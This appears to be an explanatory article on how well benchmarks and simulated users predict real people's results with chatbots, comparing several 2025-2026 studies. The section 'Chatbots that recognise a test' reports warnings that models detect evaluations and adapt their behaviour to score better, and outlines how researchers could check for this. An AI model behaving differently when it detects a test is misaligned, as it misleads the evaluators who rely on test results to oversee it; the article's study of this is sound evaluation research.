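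How researchers test a model on its own strongly affects how well its score predicts users' results. Standard benchmarks often make the model reply with a single letter, and scores obtained this way differed from the accuracy of people using the model by 21 percentage points on average. The difference fell to 10 points when researchers let the model answer freely, as it would in a chat, and then extracted its choice.

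GPT-4o beat Llama-3.1-8b by 25 points when the models answered freely on their own. The gap between their users was much smaller, at 9 points when people could go straight to the chatbot and 5 points when they had to try the question themselves first. GPT-4o's users often did worse than GPT-4o alone, while Llama's users sometimes caught its mistakes. A company that used the models' own scores to choose between a large model and a cheaper one could therefore overestimate what its customers would gain from the large one.

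Chang and colleagues looked at conversations in which users got a question wrong that GPT-4o always answered correctly alone. GPT-4o had given the right answer in only 36% of them. In the rest it gave a wrong answer or no clear answer, often because the user had asked a related but different question or left out part of the problem. Only 34% of all conversations followed the pattern assumed in benchmarks, in which the user copies the question, the model answers and the user submits that answer.

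What users typed accounted for more of the loss in this study than in Bean's. One reason may be that a maths problem has one answer, while Bean's chatbots offered users several conditions to choose from.

The studies also differ on whether AI helps. In *ChatBench*, people who answered a question alone and then with the chatbot corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed only 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. This compares using the chatbot with working alone, whereas Bean's control group could use the web. A chatbot can be much better than no help without being better than a search engine, so the choice of control group partly determines the result.

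### Simulated users

Recruiting hundreds of people is slow and expensive, so researchers would like AI models to play the users. Bean and colleagues tried this with their own scenarios by telling GPT-4o to act as a patient without medical knowledge. It consulted each of the three chatbots ten times per scenario, for a total of 300 conversations.

The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right action in 57.3%, far better than the real participants. They also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, either all ten chose the right action or none did. Their scores were a poor guide to which scenarios people found hard. With GPT-4o as the chatbot, when simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than another at choosing the action, people scored only about 3 points higher. For naming conditions, the two sets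 of scores were unrelated.

*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated users with real ones on eight features, such as message length, grammatical errors, feedback to the chatbot and what users revealed about themselves. The researchers took 1,000 real conversations from two public collections, including WildChat, and summarised the task in each. Seven simulators then attempted the same tasks with a chatbot.

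| User | Words written per conversation | Mismatch in feedback (0 = same mix as real users) | Mismatch in personal disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| UserLM, trained on real users' messages | 90 | 6.7 | 22.7 |
| GPT-4o mini, told to be a human user | 418 | 45.4 | 49.6 |
| GPT-5.2, told to be a human user | 659 | 27.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.2, given a detailed character | 2,102 | 27.3 | 91.5 |

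Simulated users generally wrote more than real users, gave more praise, volunteered more background and made fewer errors. Such users are easier for a chatbot to handle, so tests that rely on them will tend to overestimate how well it works. Giving the simulator a character suited to the task, such as a newly diagnosed diabetic, made its disclosures less realistic. The newer GPT-5.2 matched real feedback better than GPT-4o mini did, but it wrote even more.

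UserLM came closest on most features, but it was trained on WildChat, the source of some of the test conversations. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their real conversations may not represent how people use chatbots today.

*Real or Robotic?* (Ivey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with 100,000 pairs of real and simulated WildChat conversations. Agreement was relatively low, and about equally so in English, Chinese and Russian. The models were better at simulating people whose writing resembled the model's own. People who type short, vague messages are therefore among the hardest to simulate, and they are also the users a chatbot is most likely to misunderstand.

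### When a simulation can replace people

*ChatBench* offers the best evidence that training can improve a simulator. Chang and colleagues trained GPT-4o to simulate users, using their participants' conversations on 60% of the questions. On the remaining questions, the correlation between simulated and real users' accuracy rose from 0.41 to 0.63 with GPT-4o as the chatbot and from 0.39 to 0.65 with Llama.

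Testing the model alone, without a user, gave correlations of 0.49 and 0.61. The untrained simulator therefore predicted people's results less well than this benchmark, and for Llama the trained simulator was only slightly better than the benchmark. The trained simulator was also trained on data from real users of the same two chatbots on the same kinds of question, so its accuracy may not carry over to a new chatbot or a different task.

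Even an imperfect simulator can reduce the number of tasks that researchers need to test with people. They can run the simulator on a large pool of tasks, have people do a random sample of them, and calculate

corrected average = people's average on the sample + b × (simulated average on the pool − simulated average on the sample)

Here b is how much people's scores rise across tasks for each one-point rise in simulated scores. Suppose people succeed on 35% of the sampled tasks, while simulated users succeed on 60% of those tasks and 64% of the whole pool. If b is 0.5, the corrected estimate is 35 + 0.5 × (64 − 60), or 37%. The simulated users' higher success rate doesn't distort the estimate here, because the formula uses only the difference between their two averages.

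If the pool is large, the correction reduces the number of tasks that people must do to about 1 − r² of the original number, where r is the correlation between real and simulated scores. People would need to do about 58% as many tasks with the trained simulator (r = 0.65) and 84% as many with an untrained one (r = 0.4). If the correlation is close to zero, as it seems to have been when Bean's simulated patients named conditions, the simulation hardly reduces the number.

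Researchers have to estimate r with real people for each new kind of task, and again when they change the chatbot or the simulator. They should also check that the simulator ranks the systems in the same order as people do, since it could correctly identify hard tasks but still favour one system. A comparison like Liu and colleagues' can help explain a poor match, for example by showing that simulated users reveal symptoms that real users leave out.

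Some uses of simulated users need less validation. If a simulated user gets a chatbot to recommend a dangerous dose, the chatbot can make that mistake, however unrealistic the user was. But finding no such mistakes does not show that the chatbot is safe with real people. Simulated users can also be used to test a chat page before a pilot. They can't show how a conversation changes someone's loneliness or willingness to apologise, because they have no life outside the conversation.

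### Chatbots that recognise a test

A simulated conversation can also change how the chatbot behaves. The Center for Humane Technology, an American advocacy group, warns that leading models are increasingly able to detect when they are being tested and can adapt their behaviour to do better. It recommends studying logs of real use, where the model is not being tested.

The features that Liu and colleagues measured might allow a chatbot to detect a simulated user. For example, a long, polite, error-free message containing a full life story is some evidence that no ordinary person wrote it. Researchers can check by showing the chatbot a mixture of real and simulated conversations and asking it which are tests. A good score would show that the chatbot can tell them apart, but not that it behaves differently when it does. To test that, researchers would have to compare its replies to real opening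 messages with its replies to simulated ones about the same problem.

Messages from human participants may still look like a test if hundreds of people type versions of the same ten medical scenarios. Participants who describe their own problems would write more natural messages, but the researchers would then have no agreed right answer to score against.

### What agreement between methods can show

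| Comparison | What agreement supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Moving the study online did not greatly change the result | Whether people behave this way outside any study |
| Benchmark | People get roughly what the model can offer | Whether they act on the advice, and whether the product matches the version tested |
| Simulated users | The simulator works for these tasks and these systems | New tasks, new models and effects on people's lives |

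The laboratory is a poor standard for everyday use of AI, although researchers often treat it as the standard and may be right to for measurements such as reaction times. People normally consult a chatbot on their own phones, in accounts that may keep information about them, about problems they might not mention with a researcher nearby. They can also look elsewhere or ignore the reply. A laboratory that supplies the computer, the chatbot and the problem removes most of these conditions. If people confide less in a chatbot in the laboratory than at home, the result from home is probably closer to ordinary use.

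Studies can sometimes be both realistic and controlled. Kumle, Brazier and colleagues (2026), in *Running virtual reality experiments online*, argue that useful findings need realistic settings and representative participants, and suggest combining virtual reality with online testing to get both. Evaluating chatbots in people's own accounts can serve a similar purpose, with randomly assigned questions or settings providing the control.

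Bean and colleagues recommend moving to more realistic conditions once chatbots succeed with written scenarios. For example, researchers could recruit people who are about to look up a symptom of their own, randomly assign them to use a chatbot or their usual sources, and ask a few weeks later whether they saw a doctor and what the diagnosis was. A nurse would have to be on call, because some participants would really be ill.
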